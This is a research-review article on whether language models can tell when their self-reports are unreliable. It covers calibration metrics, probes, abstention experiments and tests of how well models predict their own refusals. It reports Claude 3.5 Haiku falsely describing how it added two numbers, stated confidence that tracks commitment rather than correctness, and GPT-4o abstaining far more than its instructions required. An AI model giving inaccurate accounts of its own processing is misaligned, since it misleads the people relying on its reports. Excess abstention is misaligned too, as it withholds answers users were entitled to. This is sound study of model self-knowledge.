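# Whether AI models can tell when their own introspective reports are unreliable

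## What it means to flag an unreliable self-report, and how to score it

An introspective report is a statement that a language model makes about its own internal state, processing or dispositions, such as whether it knows a fact, how it reached an answer, or what it would do in some situation. Many of these reports are wrong. Flagging an unreliable report means giving it lower confidence or declining to make it. Whether a model can do this is a separate question from how often it errs, and researchers have measured it much less.

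A model can answer a question correctly and still misdescribe how it reached the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from the AI company Anthropic, for the sum of 36 and 59. The model answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers traced the computation that produced the 95 and found a different method. One route through the model estimated the rough size of the sum, near 92. A parallel route worked out the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combined the two results.

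A useful warning would accompany the explanation about carrying the 1 and would be absent, or weaker, on reports that the model gets right. A general statement that language models cannot always observe their own workings is true but of little use to a reader, because the model could attach it to a correct explanation too. A single exchange therefore cannot show whether a model flags its errors. Testing this requires many reports, some right and some wrong, and a record of which were which.

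### State, report and confidence

In the addition example, the state is the two parallel routes inside the model and their combination. The introspective report is the sentence about carrying the 1. Report confidence is the probability that this sentence is correct, which a researcher can obtain by asking the model for a number or by measuring how strongly the model favours one reply over another. Haiku's reply included no such number. Answer confidence is the probability that the sum is correct. Even a justified 99% confidence in the answer 95 would not show whether the model had carried the 1.

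States of this kind consist of activations, the numbers that a model computes while it processes text. The model passes each word, or piece of a word, through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for that piece. These numbers vary with the input. The model computes them using its weights, which change only during training. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text. Post-training is everything after that, such as training on example conversations and rewarding replies that human raters prefer, and it shapes how the model answers and behaves.

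The distinction matters because a model may learn a skill and learn to describe that skill in different ways. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to the circuit study, suggests that the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to do the sums without any such guide. A developer could presumably then use post-training to make a model add a caveat to every remark about its inner workings, or always sound assured, without much changing how it adds numbers. Post-training can also affect how confident a model is in its answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that post-training with human feedback made the answer probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4 match its accuracy less closely, possibly because the reward models in such training favour confident replies.

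Suppose a model makes 100 introspective reports, 60 of them correct, and adds the same caution to all 100. A report with the caution has a 60% chance of being correct, the same as a report picked at random. This standing disclaimer may help a reader who began by believing every report, but it doesn't help anyone tell which reports are more likely to be correct. The same is true if the model states 95% confidence every time, or if it declines every question about itself, which avoids all errors but gives no information. Abstention works as a flag only if the model abstains more often on the questions it would have answered incorrectly.

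### Finding out whether a report is true

To test whether flags track accuracy, a researcher needs to know which reports are accurate, and most introspective reports can't be checked against a known answer. When a model explains why it recommended one flat over another, the user has nothing to compare the explanation with. Tracing tools help only occasionally. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also works through a simplified replacement of the original model, so they have to test its findings by altering the original and watching the output. For example, in a prompt where the model completes the year of a journal citation, they replaced the digit table's entry for 6 and 9 with the entry for 9 and 9, and the year changed from 1995 to 1998. Tracing a prompt of some tens of words takes a few hours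 of human work, so checking thousands of reports this way is impractical.

One way round the problem is to ask for a report that later behaviour can confirm or refute. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, used two separate conversations for each trivia question, asking the question itself in one and only whether the model knew the answer in the other. The model therefore cannot inspect its answer before claiming to know it, and the claim can be checked against whether the answer is correct. The method takes little effort and scales well, but it works only for reports that have a visible consequence. A model can also do well without consulting its own state, for instance by saying no whenever a question looks obscure. Park and colleagues tried to limit this shortcut by teaching models invented facts and then testing whether the models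 could tell which invented facts they had learned.

The other way is to put a known state into the model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) does this with concept injection, in which the experimenter adds a vector that represents a chosen concept to the model's activations and asks the model what it notices. Because the experimenter chose the concept, they know what a correct report would be. Sham trials, which ask the same questions but leave the activations unchanged, are necessary because a model that claims a change every time would otherwise appear to have perfect detection.

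Sham trials do not rule out every way a model could report correctly without introspecting. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) adds two comparisons. A random disturbance, tuned to disrupt the model's output as much as the planted change does, gives a baseline for noticing damage of any sort. A second copy of the model, which sees only the visible text, gives a baseline for what an outsider could infer by reading. A model may well be affected by a change that it cannot report, so Ferrara also distinguishes whether the model still does its original task, whether the planted change affects it at all, and whether it can report the change.

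A compromise between predicting behaviour and planting a state is to measure a naturally occurring state and ask the model to report the measurement. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment of this type and found that the model could apparently guess the answers from the text. The original researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to the model's activations, shown the model some sentences with their group labels, and asked it to label new ones. The model did this well above chance, but simple classifiers that Singh and colleagues trained on the input representations alone, before any layer had processed them, did as well or better. When they scrambled the labels so that the groups no longer matched anything in the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.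 Singh and colleagues therefore argue that any test of introspection must require privileged access, meaning that the report must depend on something about the model's state that can't be inferred from the input.

They also require the model to represent its own state as a state. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large, and it would be accurate without any self-monitoring in this sense. This requirement seems too strict for flagging errors. A smoke detector does not represent itself as detecting smoke, but people are right to act on its alarm. The source of the signal still affects how well a result generalizes. A model that rates its own reports by how odd the question sounds will fail to flag its errors on ordinary-sounding questions, and a test made up of odd questions would not reveal this failure.

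### Calibration and discrimination

Once each report has a verdict and a confidence, we can measure calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of reports that turn out correct, so about 80% of reports given at 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates correct reports from wrong ones. A model can have either without the other. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, imagines a model that always claims 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the opposite case of a respondent who says 100% whenever right and 99% whenever wrong. These confidences separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly but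 would badly mislead anyone who took the 99% at face value.

In an invented example, three models make the same 100 introspective reports, of which 60 are correct. The reports fall into two batches of 50, with 45 correct in the first and 15 in the second. The models differ only in the confidence they attach to the reports.

| | Confidence on batch 1 (45 of 50 correct) | Confidence on batch 2 (15 of 50 correct) | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy on the most confident half |
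|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 | 60% (no basis for choosing) |
| Model B | 99% | 80% | 0.295 | 0.279 | 0.81 | 90% |
| Model C | 90% | 30% | 0 | 0.150 | 0.81 | 90% |

Expected calibration error groups reports by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − mean confidenceₖ|

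Here nₖ is the number of reports in group k and N is the total number of reports. Model B has a gap of 9 points in the first batch and 50 in the second, which gives 0.295. Models A and C both have no gap, although C's confidence is far more useful than A's.

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the confidence cᵢ in each report and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a correct report and 0 for a wrong one:

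Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better. The score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating correct reports from incorrect ones, plus a term that depends only on the overall share of correct reports. For Model B, that is 0.129 − 0.090 + 0.240 = 0.279. Its penalty is larger than its credit, so it scores worse than Model A, even though Model A's confidence does not help identify which reports are correct.

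AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct report has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c_correct > c_wrong) + ½ × P(c_correct = c_wrong)

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Models B and C have the same AUROC because it depends only on the order of the confidences. For the same reason, a developer who knows how often B is right at each confidence level can correct its numbers afterwards, by reading 99% as 90% and 80% as 30%, but no such relabelling would fix Model A's.

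Selective accuracy comes nearest to what a user of flags actually does, which is to set the doubtful reports aside. Coverage is the share of reports left after that:

Selective accuracy at coverage κ = correct reports among the κN most confident, divided by κN

At full coverage, all three models score 60%. At half coverage, B and C rise to 90%, while A stays at 60% because it gives no basis for choosing which reports to keep. Cacioli compared how much accuracy four small open models gained from this kind of abstention when answering factual questions. The ranking followed how informative each model's confidence was, not how accurate the model was. Four models is a small sample, but the result is what we would expect from the arithmetic.

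For yes-or-no reports the usual measure comes from signal detection theory, the branch of psychology and engineering that deals with telling a signal from noise. Let T be the detection rate, the share of trials with a planted change on which the model says yes (also known as the hit rate), and let F be the false positive rate, the share of sham trials on which it says yes. Then

d′ = z(T) − z(F)

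where z converts a proportion into the matching position on a standard bell curve. A model that says yes equally often in both conditions gets a d′ of 0, however often that is. Researchers use the same formula for confidence, with "high confidence on correct reports" in place of T and "high confidence on wrong reports" in place of F. In the invented example those rates are 75% and 12.5% for Models B and C, if the first batch counts as high confidence, and d′ comes to about 1.8.

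The rate at which claims match outcomes is a poor substitute for d′, as the trivia experiment of Park and colleagues illustrates. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered about 93% of their questions correctly and claimed to know the answer to about 96%. Its claims matched outcomes on 91% of questions, the highest rate among the three commercial models compared, but a model with 93% accuracy that always claimed to know would have matched on 93%. Gemini's d′ was the lowest of the three, at 0.68, against 0.94 for GPT 5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The published rates imply that Gemini claimed to know the answer to roughly 88% of the questions it got wrong.

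Errors in marking the reports affect all of these measures. Cacioli had to revise an earlier version of the study after finding that the automatic marker had rejected 53% of the answers that human judges accepted from one model, and 26% from another, largely because it failed to recognize correct answers inside longer sentences. After the correction, the model whose confidence had ranked as the most informative of the four dropped to third. Introspective reports are harder to mark than trivia answers. A model with a planted concept of "ocean" might report waves, and the experimenter has to decide beforehand whether that counts.

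### How far to trust a yes and a no

Someone who reads a single report from a model wants to know neither T nor F. They want the probability that something changed, given that the model said it did. This depends also on b, the share of trials on which there is a change:

P(change | yes) = bT / (bT + (1 − b)F)

P(no change | no) = (1 − b)(1 − F) / ((1 − b)(1 − F) + b(1 − T))

Suppose half the trials in an experiment contain a planted change, and a model detects 20% of those changes and raises a false alarm on 1% of the sham trials. Its positive reports are right about 95% of the time, but its negative reports are right only about 55% of the time, hardly better than chance. Averaging the two figures would hide that the model's positive reports are trustworthy and its negative ones nearly worthless.

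Now suppose changes are rare, occurring in one trial in a hundred, with T and F as before. A yes is right only 17% of the time. A no is right 99.2% of the time, but this is barely better than the 99% the model would get by always answering no. The model is the same in both settings, yet to be calibrated it would need to attach 95% confidence to a yes in the first and 17% in the second. To do that, it would need some idea of how common changes are, which it cannot get from its own activations.

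When b is small, the chance that a yes is correct depends heavily on F, which experiments often measure imprecisely. If a model raises no false alarms in 100 sham trials, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. If one trial in a hundred contains a change, a rate of 3% would lower the chance that a yes is correct from 17% to about 6%. (A count of zero also makes z(F) infinite, so d′ can't be calculated without a correction.) T also depends on the strength and kind of change the experimenter plants. Lindsey's preferred explanation of the injection results is that a model has several separate mechanisms, each serving one narrow kind of report. If that is right, we can infer little about one kind of report from the rates for another.

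### The human precedent

Most of these methods come from psychophysics, where researchers have long separated performing a task from judging one's own performance. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, set out the standard scheme. A person first makes a type 1 decision, such as whether a faint pattern was present, and then a type 2 judgement of how likely that decision is to be correct. Fleming and Lau distinguish bias, the general tendency to report high or low confidence, from sensitivity, which is the same as discrimination. A cautious person may rate every decision as doubtful and still have some sense of which ones were correct. They also warn against using d′ for confidence ratings, because it assumes that confidence in right and wrong answers follows bell curves of equal width, which it does not. They consider the area under the ROC curve safer.

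If we apply this scheme to introspection in models, the introspective report is the type 1 decision and the confidence in that report is the type 2 judgement. Fleming and Lau point out that someone who performs a two-choice task at chance cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones, since the right ones are flukes. Similarly, a model that guesses when it reports on its state should have little basis for rating those reports, provided that the rating draws on the same evidence as the report. If a model fails to tell its accurate reports from its inaccurate ones, the cause may therefore be poor introspection rather than a separate failure to judge the reports.

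Psychologists correct for this with meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. The ratio of meta-d′ to the actual d′ gives the share of the available evidence that reached the confidence judgement, so a ratio of 0.7 means that 30% was lost. The correction needs a task with two alternatives, such as "was anything changed?" It fails for questions like "which concept was it?", where the ratio comes out near 1 whatever the model does, as Cacioli found with open-ended trivia.

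Human self-reports are not a fully reliable standard either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which people gave wrong accounts of their own mental processes. In one, experimenters changed people's opinions by having them write an essay against their own view, then asked what they had thought a week earlier. The subjects said their opinion had been the same all along, although the experimenters had their earlier answers on file. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own behaviour often infer the cause from a general theory of what would plausibly produce it, rather than observing it. Other psychologists thought this reading was too pessimistic and defended verbal reports as evidence.

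Nisbett and Wilson noted that people asked how they came up with their mother's maiden name tend to say that it just came to them, which is a kind of abstention. The same people answer fluently when asked why they like someone. On this account, willingness to answer varies with the question but not with access to the process. Nisbett and Wilson also allowed that people's explanations are sometimes correct, but held that in those cases the theory behind the explanation merely happens to fit. A schoolchild who explained 36 + 59 in Haiku's words would likely be right. Haiku has learned from many such explanations, so its reports about itself may be true wherever its own method happens to match the one people describe.

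## Confidence in factual answers

Researchers have tested answer confidence more than any other form of self-knowledge in language models, largely because it is easy to score. They can ask a model thousands of trivia questions and check whether it was more confident when it was right, which it often is. A model that can tell its doubtful answers from its sound ones may also be able to do this with its reports about itself, depending on where its answer confidence comes from.

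### P(True) and P(IK)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied Anthropic models of up to 52 billion weights, almost all without post-training. On multiple-choice questions, the largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the lettered options. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse. Comparing the given options is apparently easier for the models than judging whether any of them is true.

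For questions without answer options, the researchers had the model write an answer, then showed it the question with that "proposed answer" and asked whether the answer was true or false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true". With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was near 50% for most answers and poorly calibrated. With 20 worked examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were correct much more often than the model's answers overall. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them helped further when answers were short, though any reader of those attempts could also use the agreement between them as evidence.

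P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is the model's estimate, from the question alone, of how likely it is to answer correctly. The researchers had the model attempt each question 30 times, then trained it to predict the share of correct attempts. They trained one version only on trivia and another on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python programming. Neither version was trained on the maths word problems.

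| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

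The version trained on trivia ranked arithmetic problems very well, but its confidence scores for them were badly calibrated. On story completion it gave low scores to nearly everything, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Broader training helped even on the word problems, though it made the model overconfident on them instead of underconfident.

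P(IK) could also measure how hard a question is for anyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size and design that were trained on different text. On trivia questions that only model A could answer, A's average P(IK) was 0.463. On questions that only model B could answer, it was 0.408. B showed a similar difference in the opposite direction, so P(IK) contained a little information specific to each model. The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's successes. B predicted A's successes as well as A did, with an AUROC of 0.863 in both cases. A was slightly worse than B at predicting B's successes, with an AUROC of 0.846 against 0.872. With the right training data, a different model could therefore predict which questions a model would answer correctly nearly as well as the model itself could.

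### Whether models act on their confidence

A researcher can compute a good confidence score from a model's output probabilities even if none of the model's behaviour depends on it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used a four-phase procedure to test whether a model's choice to answer or abstain depends on its confidence.

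In Phase 1, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual questions, each with four options and no way to abstain. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its chosen option, then used separate questions to rescale these probabilities to match its accuracy. The rescaled probability is the model's measured confidence. They also asked the model to rate its confidence in words, and this rating is its stated confidence.

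Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. The researchers modelled these choices as

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C × C + β_D × D)

where C is measured confidence from Phase 1, D is the share of 20 runs with shuffled options in which GPT-4o got the question right, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Setting P(abstain) to one half gives the implicit threshold, the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain:

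C₅₀ = −(β₀ + β_D × D) / β_C

GPT-4o switched from abstaining to answering at about 77% confidence. The switch was gradual: each ten-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstention by about 12 points. Confidence affected abstention roughly ten times as much as question difficulty, the question's wording and topic, or the amount of relevant outside text a search could find.

The model used its confidence rather inefficiently. It answered 69.1% of questions correctly when it could choose which to answer, against 63.7% when it had to answer them all. On the separate questions, measured confidence had an AUROC of 0.90. If that held for the main set, withholding the least confident 57% of the Phase 1 answers would have made at least 81% of the remaining answers correct.

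Phase 3 tested causation by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations, as in concept injection, and observing its behaviour. This requires access to the activations, so the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They averaged its activations over 25 questions where it strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining, and subtracted the average over 25 where the preference was weak. They then added or subtracted the resulting vector while Gemma worked through 500 new questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

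Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The 67% is hard to accept as stated because the steering vector and the measure of its effect both used the probability of the best answer relative to the probability of abstaining. The vector would therefore probably change abstention even if it had nothing to do with whether answers were correct. Measured confidence in Gemma also separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.62. The experiment shows convincingly that an internal state controls abstention in Gemma, but it gives much weaker evidence that this state is an estimate of whether the answer is right.

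In Phase 4, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o took account of both the threshold and its own confidence, but it was far more cautious than its instructions required. When its measured confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. Gemma largely ignored the same instruction until the researchers reworded it.

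### Stated confidence and commitment

In all four models the researchers tested, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after they controlled for measured confidence. Yet stated confidence was worse than measured confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. This combination is odd if stated confidence is an estimate of correctness.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, followed this up with a design in two stages. The model first answers a question and, in a separate prompt, rates its confidence, without knowing that it will later be able to abstain. It then sees its answer again and decides whether to show it to a fictitious user or to reply "I don't know". Kumaran scored each set of ratings against both outcomes and took the difference:

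decision–truth gap = AUROC for the decision to commit or abstain − AUROC for correctness

Stated confidence separated kept from withheld answers better than it separated right from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.16 higher on average across eight models, four sets of questions, and two versions each of the abstention prompt and the rating scale. Measured confidence showed no clear difference between the two. In the four models that answered without extended reasoning, stated confidence was a poor guide to correctness, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for measured confidence.

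Even if a model honestly reported a noisy estimate of its correctness, its ratings could predict abstention better than correctness, because the model would use that same estimate to decide whether to answer. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that measured confidence could predict and tested the remainder. In the non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence includes a separate component, a readiness to commit to the answer.

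This test seems less decisive than Kumaran suggests. If the model misjudges an answer and that misjudgement affects both its confidence rating and its later decision whether to abstain, the remainder would consist of that misjudgement. It would then also predict abstention without predicting correctness. On either reading, the information that stated confidence adds to the output probabilities in these models is mostly about what the model will do next.

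The activations show a similar pattern. Kumaran trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on Gemma 4 31B's activations just after the answer and before any mention of abstaining. The probes predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. The four reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, also had a gap, with a median of 0.16. In these models, however, stated confidence predicted correctness better than measured confidence in four of seven comparisons, probably because the probability of the final answer captures little of the uncertainty in a long chain of reasoning.

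Another study from the same group found stated confidence more informative. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions in its own words, rate its confidence, and then judge whether each answer was correct. Stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.74, close to the 0.76 for output probabilities. Among the wrong answers, stated confidence also predicted which ones Gemma would later judge incorrect, with an AUROC of 0.737, while output probabilities did no better than chance. A probe on the activations predicted these judgments far better, with an AUROC of 0.958.

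Gemma endorsed 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. About 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong. Only 82% of the answers it endorsed were correct, compared with 76% of its answers overall. Gemma's activations contained a good deal of information about which errors it would catch.

### Reading confidence from activations

When a model states its confidence badly, a probe on its activations may be able to recover a more accurate figure. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues at Goodfire and Eternis (2026) tested this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, using a model built by Eternis that reads news articles and forecasts events. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. Across 3,020 forecasts, the probe more than halved the expected calibration error, from 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities to 0.044. The probe was no better at separating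 right forecasts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758 for the stated probabilities.

This model's stated probabilities were therefore wrong only in scale, and relabelling could correct them, as with Model B in the earlier example. The probe also had the advantage of learning from thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, while the stated probabilities received no such correction. When Sarfati and colleagues relabelled the stated confidence of a maths model trained to report it accurately, its calibration error was slightly lower than the probe's (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe still discriminated better than any alternative they tried.

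The results for GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model, are better evidence that activations contain information missing from the model's stated confidence. The probe had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence, and its advantage remained after the researchers removed cases where the model had already written a probability in its reasoning.

Even so, a probe could predict a model's errors without detecting any judgement the model makes about itself. In the Eternis model, probes did about as well at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, as later. The model was right at least 86% of the time when the articles in the prompt mentioned the correct answer, and no more than a third of the time when they did not. A probe might do well partly by detecting how informative the articles were, which an outsider could also judge.

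### The Delegate Game

Another weakness of stated confidence is that a model can imitate how people talk about being sure. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids this by borrowing a method from research on animals, which cannot rate their confidence but can decline a difficult trial. In the Delegate Game, a model tries to maximise its team's correct answers by either answering each question itself or passing it to a teammate whose record on earlier questions it has seen. A model that can tell what it knows should hand over the questions it would get wrong.

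Ackerman first tested whether each model could answer each question, then measured how well the result predicted whether the model delegated that question, controlling for surface cues such as topic and length. Many of the 17 models did better than chance, but the highest partial correlation was 0.3, where 1 is perfect. Because correctness is a crude measure of confidence, Ackerman also used how evenly a model had spread its probability over the answer options, which gave correlations of up to nearly 0.5.

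The models often relied on how hard a question looked. Several delegated numerical questions more often, although they were better than average at those. A model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer, combined with other visible features of the question, often predicted its choices as well as its own record did. Only Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever did better than both always answering and always delegating, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets. Some models, particularly OpenAI's, did badly because they were reluctant to delegate at all, which is unrelated to self-knowledge. Newer models generally did better, and the newest in the study date from August 2025, so current ones may well improve on these results.

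### What carries over to introspective reports

Much of a model's confidence in its answers could come from two cues that don't require introspection. One is how familiar or difficult the question looks, which would explain why one model could predict another's successes so well. The other is how consistently the model gives the same answer. Both cues work because the training text contains the relevant facts. When many documents make the same claim, the model tends to repeat it consistently, and the claim is usually true.

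Claude 3.5 Haiku falsely reported that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. That explanation is familiar, and Haiku would probably give it nearly every time, so familiarity and consistency would both make it more confident in the false report.

The evidence does apply directly to one kind of introspective report, a claim to know a fact. Confidence in "I know the capital of Chad" is nearly the same as confidence in the answer. The evidence applies less well even to closely related reports. Ackerman also ran a Second Chance Game, in which a model is told that its earlier answer was wrong, without being shown that answer, and has to give a different one. To succeed, it must anticipate what it would have said. At best, models changed their answers about half as often as they should have, and the models that did well were not the ones that did well at delegating. If a model's ability to tell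 whether it can answer doesn't predict its ability to tell what it would answer, there is little reason to expect either ability to predict how well it reports on its activations.

The remaining evidence mostly concerns what models can do. The steering results show that an internal state can determine whether a model answers, and the probes show that activations can contain information about errors that the stated confidence omits. A model could therefore flag a doubtful introspective report if its activations differed between accurate and inaccurate reports. Experiments on factual questions cannot establish whether activations differ in this way. Planting a state in the model is a cleaner test because the question is the same on every trial, so its familiarity cannot distinguish accurate reports from inaccurate ones.

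Kumaran's finding about commitment applies to introspection more directly than any of the successes do, because "I am 80% sure" is itself an introspective report. If it partly reflects whether the model will stand by its answer, then even this simple self-report is not purely an estimate of accuracy. Kumaran gives the same warning about studies that treat self-reports as evidence about internal states. A model's 90% confidence in its account of how it added two numbers may reflect only that it would repeat the account if asked again. Researchers could test this by scoring confidence in reports about planted states against both the accuracy of the reports and whether the model later stands by them.

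## Confidence in predictions of the model's own refusals

A model's prediction that it will refuse a request is an introspective report, because it is about the model's own behavior, and anyone can check it by sending the request. The model's confidence in that prediction is report confidence. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) collected predictions and confidence from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B.

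### The experiment

Gondil assembled 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, including weapons, fraud, self-harm and privacy, and graded each from level 1 (clearly safe) to level 5 (clearly harmful). Adding two paraphrases of each request gave 900 versions per model, plus some extra ones for Llama. In one conversation, the model saw a request, predicted whether it would refuse, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a fresh conversation. An automatic classifier sorted each response as a full refusal, a partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Gondil counted partial refusals as refusals.

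| Model | Accuracy of predictions | d′ | Calibration error | Share of predictions rated 5 | Accuracy when rated 5 | Accuracy when rated lower (arithmetic) | AUROC of a 5 against a lower rating (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | 0.048 | 65.2% | 96.4% | 87% | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | 0.017 | 85.4% | 98.3% | 80% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | 0.095 | 87.0% | 89.8% | 83% | 0.54 |
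| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | 0.216 | 79.1% | 76.3% | 94% | 0.41 |

The last two columns are arithmetic from Gondil's figures. If A is overall accuracy, κ the share of predictions rated 5, and A₅ the accuracy of those predictions, then

accuracy below the top rating = (A − κA₅) / (1 − κ)

For Sonnet 4.5 this is (95.7 − 0.854 × 98.3) / 0.146, or about 80%. The AUROC here depends only on whether the rating was 5, so using the full scale might give somewhat different values.

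The d′ column shows how well the models' predictions separated requests they would refuse from requests they would answer. All four models did this well. They differed much more in how well their confidence ratings separated correct predictions from wrong ones.

Confidence ratings below 5 were useful for flagging Sonnet 4.5's errors. These ratings covered 15% of its predictions and about two-thirds of its errors. Sonnet 4's lower ratings also covered about two-thirds of its errors, but they applied to 35% of its predictions.

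GPT-5.2's confidence ratings were at best weakly related to its accuracy. Gondil reports that 80% of its errors had the top confidence rating. But 87% of all its predictions had that rating, so if confidence were unrelated to accuracy, about 87% of the errors would have it too. The gap between 80% and 87% depends on about 20 errors among 117 lower-rated predictions, so it could be chance.

Llama's rating pointed the wrong way. Its predictions were right 94% of the time when it was less than fully confident and 76% of the time when it gave a 5. Someone who reviewed only its doubtful predictions would have checked the better ones. Most of its errors were refusals that never happened: it was wrong about 31% of the requests it consistently answered, but only 1% of those it consistently refused. It may have been most confident when predicting refusal, which would explain the reversal, although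 Gondil does not break the ratings down this way. (Llama's d′ is also doubtful. Together with the published measure of its bias, it implies that Llama wrongly predicted refusal for about 22% of the requests it answered, which doesn't fit the 31%.)

### From ratings to probabilities

To calculate a calibration error, Gondil had to convert the ratings from 1 to 5 into probabilities, but does not explain how. Gondil probably divided each rating by 5, so that a 5 means 100% and a 4 means 80%. If we treat every rating below 5 as a 4, this method gives results within 0.003 of all four published calibration errors.

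Sonnet 4.5 looks almost perfectly calibrated when a rating of 5 is converted to 100% and a 4 to 80%, because its predictions were right 98% of the time at 5 and 80% of the time at lower ratings. But the model never claimed to be 100% or 80% confident. Converting a 5 to 90% and a 4 to 70% seems an equally natural reading of "how confident are you?" This would raise Sonnet 4.5's calibration error to about 0.09 and lower GPT-5.2's to about 0.02, reversing their order.

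The published calibration errors therefore depend heavily on a choice the models did not make. That choice does not affect the AUROCs, which depend only on the order of the ratings.

### Near the refusal boundary

Most of the 300 requests were easy to predict. The Claude models responded inconsistently to the three versions of a request in only 32 to 38 cases, and GPT-5.2 did so in 75. A set with more borderline requests would therefore have produced lower overall accuracy.

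Gondil reports that d′ falls by 40 to 75% near the boundary. For GPT-5.2, it was 1.78 on requests the model consistently answered and 0.51 on those it usually answered but sometimes refused. These values are not comparable. The first group contains no refusals to predict, so the detection rate is undefined, and the correction Gondil uses to avoid infinite values sets it to 50% whatever the model predicted. The 1.78 therefore reflects only how seldom GPT-5.2 wrongly predicted refusal.

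Accuracy gives a safer comparison. Sonnet 4.5 correctly predicted its own behavior on 99% of the requests it consistently answered and 97% of those it consistently refused, but on only 78 to 79% of those where its behavior varied. Accuracy on the variable requests fell to 75% for Sonnet 4 and 66 to 69% for GPT-5.2.

With three versions of each request, a predictor that always guessed the model's usual response would be right two times out of three. GPT-5.2 did no better. The Claude models did somewhat better, which suggests that they could partly predict which wording would lead them to refuse, although each result comes from only about 100 predictions. Gondil does not report how accurate the highest-confidence predictions were within this group, where a reliable way to tell which predictions to trust would be most valuable.

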